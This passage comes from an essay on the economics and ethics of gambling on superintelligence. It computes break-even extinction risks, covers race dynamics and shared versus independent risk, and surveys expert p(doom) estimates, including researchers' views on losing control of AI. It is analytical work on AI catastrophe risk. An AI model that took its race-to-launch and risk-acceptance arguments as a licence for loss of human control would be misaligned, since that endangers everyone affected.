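### If somebody else will launch anyway

In all these models one decision-maker sets the date. For a company or country in a race, declining may mean only that a rival launches instead. Suppose the risk p is the same whoever launches, and surviving is worth U1 to the side that goes first and U2 to the other. Going first gives (1 − p) × U1, and holding back while the rival launches gives (1 − p) × U2. The factor (1 − p) cancels, so each side should go first whenever U1 is larger, even if p is 90 percent.

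*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same cancellation in a more detailed model of a race to advanced AI, where the size of the catastrophe does not slow the players down. The cancellation depends on each side believing that the other will launch soon and at the same risk. If holding back would persuade the rival to wait, or give safety research more time, it becomes more valuable and p matters again.

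### Taking the bet again

A modest risk adds up when people repeat it. Taking ten pills that each carry a 5 percent risk gives a 1 − 0.95^10 = 40 percent chance of death. To be worth taking, each pill has to make life 1/0.95 times as good, an improvement of about 5 percent. These improvements compound, so ten pills have to make life 1.67 times as good. Someone with 40 years left needs 2.1 extra years for the first pill and 3.3 for the tenth, because by then they have more years to lose. The ten pills together require about 27 extra years.

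If the prize comes only after the last pill, continuing becomes more worthwhile with each pill survived. Suppose taking all ten pills adds 20 years to someone's remaining 40. At the start this is a bad bet, because a 60 percent chance of 60 years is worth only 36 years. But anyone who has survived three pills should take the other seven, since a 70 percent chance of 60 years is worth 42. Each remaining pill is as dangerous as before, but there are fewer left to take, and stopping early earns nothing for the risks already taken.

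Because the value of money has a limit, repeated bets soon reach a point where no prize is large enough. By Jones's function at γ = 2, an average American needs 1.46 times their present spending, for life, to make up for one 5 percent risk of death, and 2.84 times for two. Three such risks require about 530 times, or some $21 million a year, and no amount of money makes up for four.

If the prize is extra years of life, the value of the bet depends on how long each dose lasts. Someone who has to take the 5 percent pill again every ten years to stay young has a life expectancy of about 167 years instead of 1,400, which is still a good bet against the 40 they would otherwise expect. If they have to take it every year, they can expect only about 19 more years, so they would do better to grow old. A dose has to last a little over two years to be worth taking, about the same as the 2.1 extra years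 that make up for the risk of taking the pill once.

Superintelligence could also be a repeated bet. Bostrom treats the launch as a single event but acknowledges that it may be a gradual series of advances. If a company releases ten models and each has a 2 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the total risk is about 18 percent. Someone with Aaronson's tolerance of 0.02 could accept all ten only if every model made the world about 2 percent better than the one before. Answers to the great questions could justify the first release, but the same answers couldn't justify later ones because people would already know them.

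## When neither the odds nor the prize is known

A player of Russian roulette can work out the odds by counting the revolver's chambers, and knows the prize before pulling the trigger. With superintelligence, people have to guess at both the odds and the prize. AI researchers put the chance of disaster anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, and nobody knows whether survivors would get 1,400 healthy years, 20 or none.

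### A prize that may not arrive

Let q be the probability that someone who survives the bet actually gets the prize. Otherwise they survive and live out the L0 years they had before. Survivors then live q × L1 + (1 − q) × L0 years on average, so the break-even risk becomes

1 − L0/(q × L1 + (1 − q) × L0)

Suppose someone has 40 years left and a 10 percent chance of getting the prize if they survive the pill. If the prize is a 1,400-year life, survivors live 176 years on average, which justifies a risk of death of up to 77 percent. If the prize is 20 extra years, survivors live 42 years on average, and the break-even risk is 4.8 percent, just below the pill's 5 percent risk.

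| Chance that survivors get the prize | 1,400 years, all equal | 60 years, all equal | 1,400 years, 3% discount rate | 60 years, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 33% | 44% | 15% |
| 50% | 94% | 20% | 28% | 8% |
| 10% | 77% | 4.8% | 7% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

When the prize is uncertain, whether a very long life justifies a risk of a few percent depends on how people count the years, whereas a certain prize justified it under nearly every way of counting. At a 3 percent discount rate, a 10 percent chance of 1,400 years barely justifies the pill, and a 1 percent chance is far too small.

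The second column has a different problem. If every year counts equally, a one-in-a-thousand chance of living a million years justifies a 96 percent risk of death, almost as high as the risk a guaranteed 1,400 years would justify. A large enough promise can therefore justify almost any risk, however unlikely the promise is to be kept. Discounting prevents this by capping the value of even an endless life. People who reject discounting need another way to limit the effect of such promises, such as a γ well above Bostrom's 0.26.

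### What would come anyway

The reward is only what winning the bet would add to what people would get anyway. Medicine improves without superintelligence, so L0 should include whatever ordinary progress will add.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* has figures for both parts. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events. In mid-2026 the median expert expected US life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Six of the 16 added years would come even with slow progress. A newborn who compared 95 years with today's 79 would accept a risk of up to 17 percent, about one bullet in six chambers. The right comparison is with 85 years, which lowers the acceptable risk to 10.5 percent.

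The correction hardly changes the break-even risk for the largest prizes. If ordinary medicine raised L0 from 40 years to 50, that risk would fall only from 97 to 96 percent for a 1,400-year life, but from 33 to 17 percent for a 60-year life.

Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence. They might then do best to put off the launch for 50 years, since most of them would live to see it and fewer would die during the delay than during a ten-year delay today.

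He doubts that systems just short of superintelligence will lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long trials and then reach most of the world. But any cure they do deliver belongs in L0. A drug from a narrow AI tool counts in favor of that tool and slightly weakens the case for risking everything on a superintelligence.

### What the laboratories promise

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promises AI-driven cures within a decade, according to Newsroom America's December 2026 summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In the same summary, Chris Boshoff of the drug company Pfizer says AI is spreading quietly through drug development but not revolutionizing it overnight. Demis Hassabis, who won a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, wants to end all disease through his company Isomorphic Labs, the Dutch news site WATTBA reported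 in *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026).

Isomorphic, one of the best-funded attempts to cure disease with AI, is five years old. In November 2026 it raised $5 billion and reported positive preclinical results (from before any tests in people) for its own cancer and immune-disease programs. Hassabis said the money would help move its first programs "towards clinical trials" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), so the company has yet to test a drug of its own in people.

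Most of the difficulty lies in human trials. According to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷* (2026), an enthusiastic Chinese report on Isomorphic, a new drug usually takes ten years and billions of dollars to develop, with a failure rate above 90 percent, and the company's software searches in days a range of molecules that used to take years. That speeds up the start of the process, but researchers still have to give patients the drug and wait to see what happens to them. For a drug against ageing, the wait could be very long.

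The head of Novartis expects AI to cut drug development from 12 years to eight within a decade, according to a headline in the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*. Suppose a superintelligence designed the cure for ageing on its first day, but people had to wait for trials while dying at Bostrom's rate of 2.5 percent a year. At a 3 percent discount rate, a 12-year wait would lower the break-even risk for the 1,400-year prize from 44 to 29 percent, and an eight-year wait would lower it to 34 percent. If all years count equally, a 12-year wait would lower it only from 97 to 96 percent.

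A cure also has to reach people. In 2023 tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people, though doctors can already cure two of these diseases and control the third. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many of the forecasters doubted that AI-discovered drugs would matter much in the near term, because people die of these diseases mainly because they lack money and working health systems. So q is lower for a farmer in Malawi than for a banker in Zurich, even if both survive the same launch.

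The forecasters were even more doubtful about happiness. People around the world rated their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average in 2025, and no group's median forecast rises above 6.1, however fast AI advances. Bostrom's standard case assumes life becomes twice as good. Both could be right, because a satisfaction score doesn't measure how much people want to stay alive, but the panel's forecasts don't support the doubling.

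The panel's forecasts also give little support for 1,400 years. Even in its rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median expert expects Americans to live only to 95. Häggström, who finds Bostrom's conclusion abhorrent, thinks the prospects for radical life extension "do look excellent" if people manage to build a superintelligence that does what they want. The difference may be because the forecasters picture something weaker than a superintelligence, or because a median doesn't show unlikely outcomes. An expert could expect 95 and still see a 1 percent chance of 1,400, and for anyone who counts all years equally, that 1 percent would be worth more than the ten years.

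### Estimates of the risk

The most quoted estimates come from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Half of them put the risk no higher than that of the pill, while the mean is almost the same as the risk from one round with the revolver. The mean is higher than the median because about one in 20 researchers answered 70 percent or more.

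The answers also depend on wording. In the previous year's survey, the median rose from 5 to 10 percent when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Losing control is only one way AI could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Researchers who give consistent answers about their own models are apparently as vulnerable to framing as the HIV patients were.

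The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a more precise event, a disaster caused by AI that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert on its panel puts the chance of one by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The chances by 2030 are 0.08 percent and 1 percent, respectively. Such a disaster might leave most people alive, so the chance of extinction should be lower.

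Some people inside the laboratories are far more worried. Nolan quotes Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Hubinger added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees tend to be more concerned than junior ones. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates in its notes, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Axios lists the figures of Amodei and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

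| Who | Event | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, slow AI progress | AI disaster that kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | The same | By 2100 | 10% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Hinton | Extinction | No date | 10% to 20% |
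| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| Irving | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Within three years | 70% |

These figures are hard to compare because they cover different events and periods. Williams's estimate assumes that nobody acts to prevent the disaster. Amodei's presumably includes outcomes that most people would survive, and a disempowered humanity might also live on, so only part of either number is the risk of death that the formula uses. The people named are also a poor sample, because reporters seek out alarming estimates and an employee who puts the risk at 0.1 percent has little reason to announce it. But these people have seen unreleased systems, and their own companies would probably prefer lower numbers.

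AI systems offer no independent check. Kauk asked 241 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the survey question, and their median answer was 10 percent. Nine in ten answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than the researchers' 0 to 70. But 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. More expensive models gave higher answers, about 13 percent at the top of the price range and 7 percent at the bottom. This could mean that more capable models rate the danger higher, or that they were trained on more text about it.

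### Averaging over unknown odds

Suppose a table holds two identical revolvers, one empty and one with two bullets in its six chambers. A player who picks one blindly and fires once has a one in six chance of dying, the same as with a single bullet in a six-chamber revolver. An expected-utility maximizer facing one unavoidable choice needs only this average, even though the true risk is either zero or one in three.

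So someone who trusts all the surveyed researchers equally should use their mean of 16.2 percent, not the median. Optimistic estimates can't pull an average down very far. According to Kauk, superforecasters' estimates of the danger from AI are roughly a tenth of specialists' estimates. Weighting 16 percent and 1.6 percent equally still gives about 9 percent, and even if the optimists' estimate were zero, the average would be 8 percent. To get down to 2 percent, a person has to dismiss most of the pessimists, not just be unsure about them.

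In Jones's simplest model of AI and growth, the best choice depends heavily on the yearly risk of extinction. AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year, and the risk stays constant. If γ = 1 and the risk is 1 percent a year, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in income. If the risk is 2 percent a year, society should never start. By the same equations, a planner who thinks the two risks equally likely and has to commit in advance should run the AI for about seven and a half years. Incomes would then double, at a total extinction risk of about 11 percent.

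Many people dislike unknown odds for their own sake. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn when red wins, and also when black wins. No estimate of the second urn's contents can justify both preferences, because red and black can't both make up less than half the balls.

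In the best-known rule economists have built for such people, by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), a person judges every option by the worst odds they consider credible. At a 3 percent discount rate, the break-even risk for a guaranteed prize of 1,400 years is 44 percent. A person whose worst credible risk is 70 percent, the top of the range covering nine in ten researchers' estimates, should therefore refuse the prize, though they should accept it if they used the average estimate of 16.2 percent.

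Some of the researchers answered 100 percent, and under this rule anyone who finds that answer credible has to refuse the bet, whatever the prize. But refusing has unknown odds too. If AI progresses rapidly, the expert panel puts the chance of a disaster on the same scale from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, with AI accounting for about two-thirds of that. Refusing the bet wouldn't remove the risk of nuclear war or pandemics, so a person who judges AI by its worst case has to judge a world without it the same way.

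Unknown odds do matter to an expected-utility maximizer who can find out more. Suppose the prize for playing with one of the two revolvers is six extra years on top of 40. Playing without looking gives an average of 38 years, so the player should refuse. A player who can open the cylinder first will play only if the gun is empty, and can expect 43 years, so looking is worth three years. Looking helps only because it can change the decision, so counting the bullets in a gun known to hold exactly one would be worth nothing. Research on AI risk is valuable for the same reason, though other people may die while it is being done.

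Society can also spend money to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes a one-time extinction risk that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2 percent, well below most of the estimates in the table. A person whose statistical life is worth $10 million should pay $100,000, more than a year's output per person in the United States, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. With every input at its middle value, the best level of spending on safety is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Across many random draws of the inputs, the best level averages a little over 8 percent, partly because it is zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Deciding how much to spend on safety therefore takes more than the average risk, which is enough for deciding whether to take the bet.

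### Great danger and great benefit come together

The formula with q treats the danger and the prize as separate, but a system too weak to cure ageing is probably also too weak to kill everyone. Jones argued in 2023 that the two are correlated, because the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten human existence.

Let s be the chance that AI becomes that powerful, and let d be the chance that it then kills everyone. If it doesn't, people get the prize, and if AI never becomes powerful, life goes on as before. Going ahead is worthwhile when

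s × (1 − d) × L1 + (1 − s) × L0 > L0

and s cancels, leaving d < 1 − L0/L1. Whether superintelligence is likely has no bearing on whether the bet is good. What matters is how dangerous it would be if it came.

Doubt about whether powerful AI will arrive should lower both the risk and the expected reward. Suppose someone puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent and hopes for 20 extra years, which can justify a risk of up to 33 percent. Comparing those two percentages is a mistake if the 5 percent is low only because they give powerful AI a one in ten chance of ever arriving. In that case, powerful AI is as likely to kill them as not if it does arrive. Going ahead gives 0.05 × 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 39 years, compared with 40 for declining. The opposite mistake is to dismiss the cures as hype while taking the danger at full strength.

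*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways in which humanity could escape destruction by AI. Science may fail to produce extremely powerful systems, or the world may ban them. If neither happens, the systems may have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If, for illustration, each has a 50 percent chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or about 6 percent.

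The first two kinds of escape save everyone but bring no prize. With even chances throughout, powerful AI arrives a quarter of the time, and when it does, it destroys humanity a quarter of the time. The risk to compare with the prize is therefore 25 percent, not the overall 6 percent. Twenty extra years would justify a risk of up to 33 percent if all years count equally, but only 15 percent at a 3 percent discount rate. Cappelen and colleagues also count a permanent loss of human autonomy as destruction, so people would survive some of the outcomes included in the 25 percent.

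Danger and benefit don't always go together. A terrorist could use a fairly modest system to design a virus, with no prize for anyone else, and drug-design software may bring some of the prize with little of the danger. Still, in the expert panel's two surveys, rapid progress raises both the risk of disaster and the length of life, which fits Jones's pattern. Suppose that any disaster happened when a newborn was born and killed everyone. The newborn could then expect to live 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 years with rapid progress and 0.98 × 85 = 83.3 years with slow progress, so the bet on rapid progress would gain only 2.2 years on average.

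Most people who are now 40 will be dead by 2100 and would miss many of those added years. They would still face much of the added risk, because the panel puts the chance of an AI disaster by 2050 at 5 percent with rapid progress and 1 percent with slow progress. If the disaster happened right away and killed everyone, a 40-year-old with 40 years left would need about 1.7 extra years of life from faster AI to make up for the added risk.

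## When everyone faces the same bet at once

If all 8.2 billion people alive took the pill with a 5 percent death risk, about 410 million would die, as many as now die of all causes in six and a half years. Chance would move that total by only some tens of thousands. If a single draw instead had a 5 percent chance of killing everybody and otherwise killed nobody, each person would run the same risk, and the average number of deaths would still be 410 million. But the draw would most likely kill nobody, whereas the pills are certain to kill hundreds of millions, and only the draw could wipe out the species.

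Pills that work or fail separately in each person pose an *independent risk*. A single draw that decides everyone's fate is a *shared risk*, as is launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone. People who consider only their own odds of dying can't distinguish the two.

### One coin or seven billion coins

In a 2012 post on The Big Questions, Landsburg imagined an evil alien who will either flip one coin and destroy all human life if it lands heads, or flip 7 billion coins, one for each person, and kill everyone whose coin lands heads. He asked which we should prefer.

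He gave an argument for each answer. People who think only of themselves should want the single coin. Their own chance of death is one half either way, but if they survive the 7 billion coins, half the people they love will be dead. People who care about future generations should want the 7 billion coins, because the survivors will have children and the alien will one day be forgotten.

The selfish argument still has some force at a 5 percent risk. If everybody takes the pill and the risks are independent, someone with ten people they couldn't bear to lose has a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95^10) of losing at least one of them. If a single draw decides whether everyone lives or dies, anyone who survives loses nobody.

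Most readers who answered Landsburg chose the 7 billion coins, though not always for his reason. One would choose them even if the alien had already sterilized everyone, leaving no future generations at stake, because some people would certainly go on living. Another thought the last thousand humans were worth more than any other thousand. A reader who preferred the single coin pointed out that if it lands heads, "there is no one left to weep". Another reader calculated that 7 billion flips at one per second would take over 200 years, and hoped to die naturally before being affected.

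### Why the number of people cancels out

In standard economic models, the pills and the draw are equally good bets. The planner in Jones's 2023 paper adds up everyone's utility. With N people and the same utility scale as before, the pills leave N × (1 − p) survivors with U each. The draw leaves all N people with U, but only with probability 1 − p. Both give an expected total utility of N × (1 − p) × U, and declining gives N. So N cancels, and the break-even risk is 1 − 1/U, as it was for one person.

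Jones acknowledges in his conclusion that his planner has a limitation: it treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the deaths of 10 percent of the population, because each person has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. He adds that many people feel the two should not count the same, and that this instinct could justify accepting less risk than he calculates.

The cancellation also appears in his simplest model, in which society chooses how long to run an AI that raises incomes by 10 percent a year. Another year is worthwhile as long as

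yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's spending. Jones multiplies both sides by the number of people and the length of the future, and both drop out. If the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's spending, up from six today. With γ = 2, the value of life rises much faster with income than it does with γ = 1, so society should stop after 4.5 years instead of 40. By then incomes are 57 percent higher and the total risk has reached 4 percent. With γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years and a risk of 2 percent.

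### The risks Jones's planner would take

Jones's main model is closer to the single draw, since the whole extinction risk comes at the moment people adopt the AI. Without AI, incomes grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With it, incomes either grow by 10 percent a year or become infinite at once, and the AI may also cut the death rate in half. The table gives the break-even risk of extinction in each case.

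| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2, a 5 percent shared risk is very slightly too high to accept in exchange for growth five times as fast. Even infinite income raises the break-even risk to only 7.1 percent, about half the 14.3 percent for one person whose spending would otherwise stay the same. Jones's planner has less to gain because ordinary growth would make people much richer anyway. Longer lives matter far more than money, as they did for one person.

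Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach much lower figures in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year and considers an AI that raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent. The break-even risk of immediate extinction is 45 percent with γ = 1, but only 0.28 percent with γ = 1.5 and about 0.001 percent with γ = 2. They conclude that with realistic risk aversion, society should avoid such an AI unless it is almost completely safe.

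Most of the gap between them and Jones comes from how good they assume life already is. They give life at subsistence spending a utility of zero, the same as death, and their results imply that people now spend about 47,000 times that level, which would put subsistence for an average American at around a dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, a year of life would be worth about 430 times a year's spending, while Jones uses 6. Changing only that figure from 430 to 6 raises the break-even risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. The wage studies are shaky, but nobody has used them to defend a figure like 430.

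### What a shared risk takes away

If the pill kills one person, others inherit their money, raise their children and finish their work. Leaving a fortune to heirs was one of the few things that raised the highest risk worth taking for money, but if everyone dies at once, nobody is left to inherit it.

On the other hand, nobody grieves either, which partly removes Caplan's main reason for hesitating over immortality. Landsburg tried to isolate this point with a second alien and two possible coin flips for a happy couple. One flip kills both or neither, and the other decides which of them dies. Some readers with young children preferred the second, so that the children would keep a parent, and one compared this to parents flying on separate planes.

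His follow-up, in The Big Questions' *Monthly Archive for March, 2012* (2012), removes the children. You must kill two people out of two childless couples. All four ask you to kill one from each couple, so that a loving spouse will remember whoever dies. Killing both members of one couple would leave a happy pair instead of two grieving survivors. His commenters split about evenly. Even people who care only about these four disagree about whether it is better to leave someone behind.

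The reason to fear the shared risk is clearer for a family over many generations. As Growiec and Prettner (2025) put it in *The Paradox of Doom*, "we had better not all die on the same day". If each member of every generation takes a pill with a 5 percent risk of death, slightly higher birth rates make up for the deaths. If every generation instead faces a single draw with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, the family has less than an even chance of lasting 14 generations (0.95^14 = 0.49), however many children its members have.

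Let m be the yearly chance that a person dies and M the yearly chance that humanity dies out. A selfish person discounts the future at m + M, because it doesn't matter to them which of the two kills them. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, in a family of constant size, discounts at M alone, because births replace the dead. With m at 1 percent and M at 0.1 percent, the selfish person can expect to live about 91 more years, and the family can expect to last 1,000. If M rises to 1 percent, those figures fall to 50 and 100 years.

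Growiec and Prettner conclude from this that people who come to believe in a high extinction risk should become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in anything long-term, including preventing extinction. If M is 2 percent, removing one percentage point lengthens the family's expected future from 50 years to 100. If M is 10 percent, removing one point lengthens it only from 10 years to 11, because something else will probably kill everyone soon. They make an exception for measures that people believe will work, which is a large exception because few people want to pay for a measure they expect to fail. Their conclusion applies better to people who think there are many separate dangers and can fix only one.

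Some of what people value in their own lives also depends on other people living after them. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to an ordinary age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He thinks many of them would lose interest in projects such as cancer research. According to a review on the blog Slate Star Codex, Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* that we should keep the Earth safe for our descendants in return for what our ancestors did for us.

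### The people who would never be born

The best-known argument that extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years, so killing the last 1 percent of people would also prevent nearly all of human history.

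Parfit took the *impersonal view*, on which it is a loss if good lives never come about, even though the people who would have lived them never exist. To see how much this changes the bet, let F be the number of years of future human life that someone counts for each person now alive. If the population keeps its present size for a million years, and each of those years counts fully, F is a million. Suppose also that future people would live equally well whether or not we take the bet, perhaps because humanity would find a safer route to the same cures later. The break-even risk of extinction is then

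1 − (L0 + F)/(L1 + F)

where L0 and L1 are, as before, the years that people now alive can expect without and with the prize.

| Future years counted for each person now alive | Break-even risk for 1,400 years instead of 40 | For 60 years instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 33% |
| 100 | 91% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 0.14% | 0.002% |

A 5 percent shared risk is worth taking for 1,400-year lives only if F is below about 26,000. Someone who expects a million-year future can still have a much smaller F if they give a future person's year less weight than a present person's. At a weight of 1 percent, for example, a million years count as 10,000.

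Bostrom made a similar argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He conservatively estimated that every second of delay in spreading through nearby galaxies loses roughly 100 trillion possible lives. He argued that this is a reason to be careful rather than to hurry. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so making it 1 percentage point more likely that humanity gets there at all is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His 2026 paper reaches much shorter waits because the person-affecting view leaves out the possible lives, not because he found a mistake in this calculation.

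### When caring about the future favors the bet

Ordinary discounting gives the distant future almost no value. With γ = 1.5 and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would accept certain extinction in exchange for 30 percent growth, as long as extinction came at least 196 years later. A delay of 42 years would be enough with γ = 1. Few people would accept such a deal for their great-grandchildren, and lowering the discount rate seems the obvious remedy.

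Jones finds that a lower discount rate can make his planner either more or less careful. If AI brings infinite income but does not lengthen lives, a lower rate makes the planner more careful. With γ = 2, reducing the net discount rate (the discount rate minus the birth rate) from 1 percent to −0.45 percent lowers the break-even risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. As the planner's overall discounting approaches zero, so does the break-even risk, because the planner is risking an almost endless future for a limited gain.

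If AI also cuts the death rate in half, the same change raises the break-even risk from 30 to 91 percent. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster, which offsets most of the remaining discounting. The planner's overall rate is the net discount rate plus the death rate, or 0.05 percent with AI and 0.55 percent without it. By the formula for years of life, the future is worth 1/0.0005 = 2,000 years with AI and 1/0.0055 = 182 years without it, so the break-even risk is 1 − 182/2,000, or 91 percent.

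Jones checks that this doesn't depend on endless population growth. Suppose the same number of people are born every year and each lives for a fixed time. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction in exchange. Future generations get longer lives too, so someone who cares about them has more to gain from the bet.

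The step I would question, a skeptic might say, is what happens if society declines.

In Jones's comparison, people who turn down the AI keep the old death rate forever. Suppose they could develop the same medicine safely in 100 years. Waiting would then mean 100 years at half the population, which over a million years is a loss of one part in 20,000. The break-even risk would be 0.005 percent instead of 50 percent. For anyone who counts the far future, the acceptable risk therefore depends almost entirely on whether turning down the AI means giving up the medicine forever or only delaying it.

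### The person-affecting reply

People who hold the person-affecting view answer Parfit that extinction doesn't harm people who are never born, because they never exist to miss out. On this view F is zero, and extinction is bad because it kills 8.2 billion people, who also lose whatever they hoped to leave behind. The difference between killing 99 percent of people and killing everyone is then 82 million deaths, which is terrible but far smaller than the difference between peace and killing 99 percent.

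One of Landsburg's readers gave a good version of the reply. Whether a person has a duty to have a child is a separate question from what they owe the child once it is born. Someone can feel strong duties to every child who is born without feeling any duty to have one. The alien's coin decides whether future people will exist, whereas debates about pensions or the climate concern people who will exist in any case.

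The view has drawbacks, however. Suppose a drug gave everyone alive two more healthy years but made them all permanently infertile. If the extra years outweighed the sorrow of childlessness and the hardship of a world without young people, a person-affecting planner would have to distribute it and let humanity end. Most people would want a stronger objection to ending humanity than the sorrow and hardship of those already alive.

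A second difficulty is that if a happy person who never exists has lost nothing, then a miserable person who never exists seems to have been spared nothing. Yet almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to create a child whose whole life would be agony. Defenders of the view usually count the bad lives but not the good ones, and they struggle to explain why.

Parfit raised a third problem, which undermines the reader's point about pensions. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two they change which people exist. If we use up the Earth's resources, the people who later live on what is left would not have been born had we been more careful. As long as their lives are worth living, we have made none of them worse off. A person-affecting thinker who wants to say that we have wronged them has to widen the view beyond particular people, which makes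 it harder to exclude those who would never be born.

The impersonal view is no easier to accept. With F at a million, 170,000 deaths a day count for almost nothing next to a tiny change in the odds of extinction. Growiec and Prettner also mention Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a planner who maximizes total welfare would prefer a vast population with lives barely worth living to a smaller, happier one. Many people will want a view somewhere in between. Someone who counts a thousand future years for each person now alive should refuse a 5 percent shared risk if the prize is 20 extra years, and accept it if the prize is 1,400.

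### Equal chances and equal outcomes

A shared risk has the advantage of treating everyone alike. But in 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that when risks are independent, giving people equal chances of survival always conflicts with catastrophe aversion (recounted in Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*). Catastrophe-averse planners want the total number of deaths to vary as little as possible for a given average.

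Suppose three people have enough protection for two. If two of them get full protection and the third gets none, exactly one person dies. If they split the protection equally, each has a one in three chance of dying. If those risks are independent, there is a 30 percent chance that nobody dies, a 44 percent chance of one death, a 22 percent chance of two and a 4 percent chance of three. Splitting the protection gives everyone the same odds but makes it possible for all three to die.

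Bernard and colleagues extended Keeney's result to linked risks, where the conflict can disappear, in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2018). For example, the three people could draw straws, so that they have equal odds and exactly one of them would die. They could also let one roll of a die decide for all of them.

| Arrangement | Each person's death risk | Chance that all three die | Afterwards |
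|---|---|---|---|
| Two protected, one not | 0%, 0% and 100% | 0% | One dead, two alive |
| Drawing straws | 33% | 0% | One dead, two alive |
| Independent risks | 33% | 4% | Usually some dead, some alive |
| One roll for everyone | 33% | 33% | All alive or all dead |

The last three arrangements are equally fair before anyone knows the outcome, but only the single roll is sure to leave everyone in the same position afterwards. The pills would leave 7.8 billion people with 1,400-year lives and 410 million dead, probably the most unequal outcome in history. A planner who cares about equality of outcomes therefore has a reason to prefer the single roll.

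Equality is a weak reason to prefer a single shared draw. When the draw goes badly, everyone is equal only because the people who would otherwise have survived die too, and that does the 410 million no good. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

Blanchet and colleagues consider planners who don't know how the risks are linked. If two people are protected and one isn't, the planner knows that one person will die. If all three are equally protected, the planner may be facing the straws, the single roll or anything between them. Blanchet and colleagues prove that a more equal split always makes the total number of deaths less certain in this sense, so a planner who judges by the worst credible case has to give up some equality.

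Catastrophe aversion can be a strong reason to avoid the draw. Suppose a planner thinks the badness of n deaths grows with n², so twice as many deaths are four times as bad. The 5 percent draw is then 20 times as bad as the 5 percent pills, and as bad as pills that kill 22 percent of people. The draw would be no worse than the 5 percent pills only if its risk were 0.25 percent or less. Even if badness grows with n^1.1, the 5 percent draw is 35 percent worse than the 5 percent pills.

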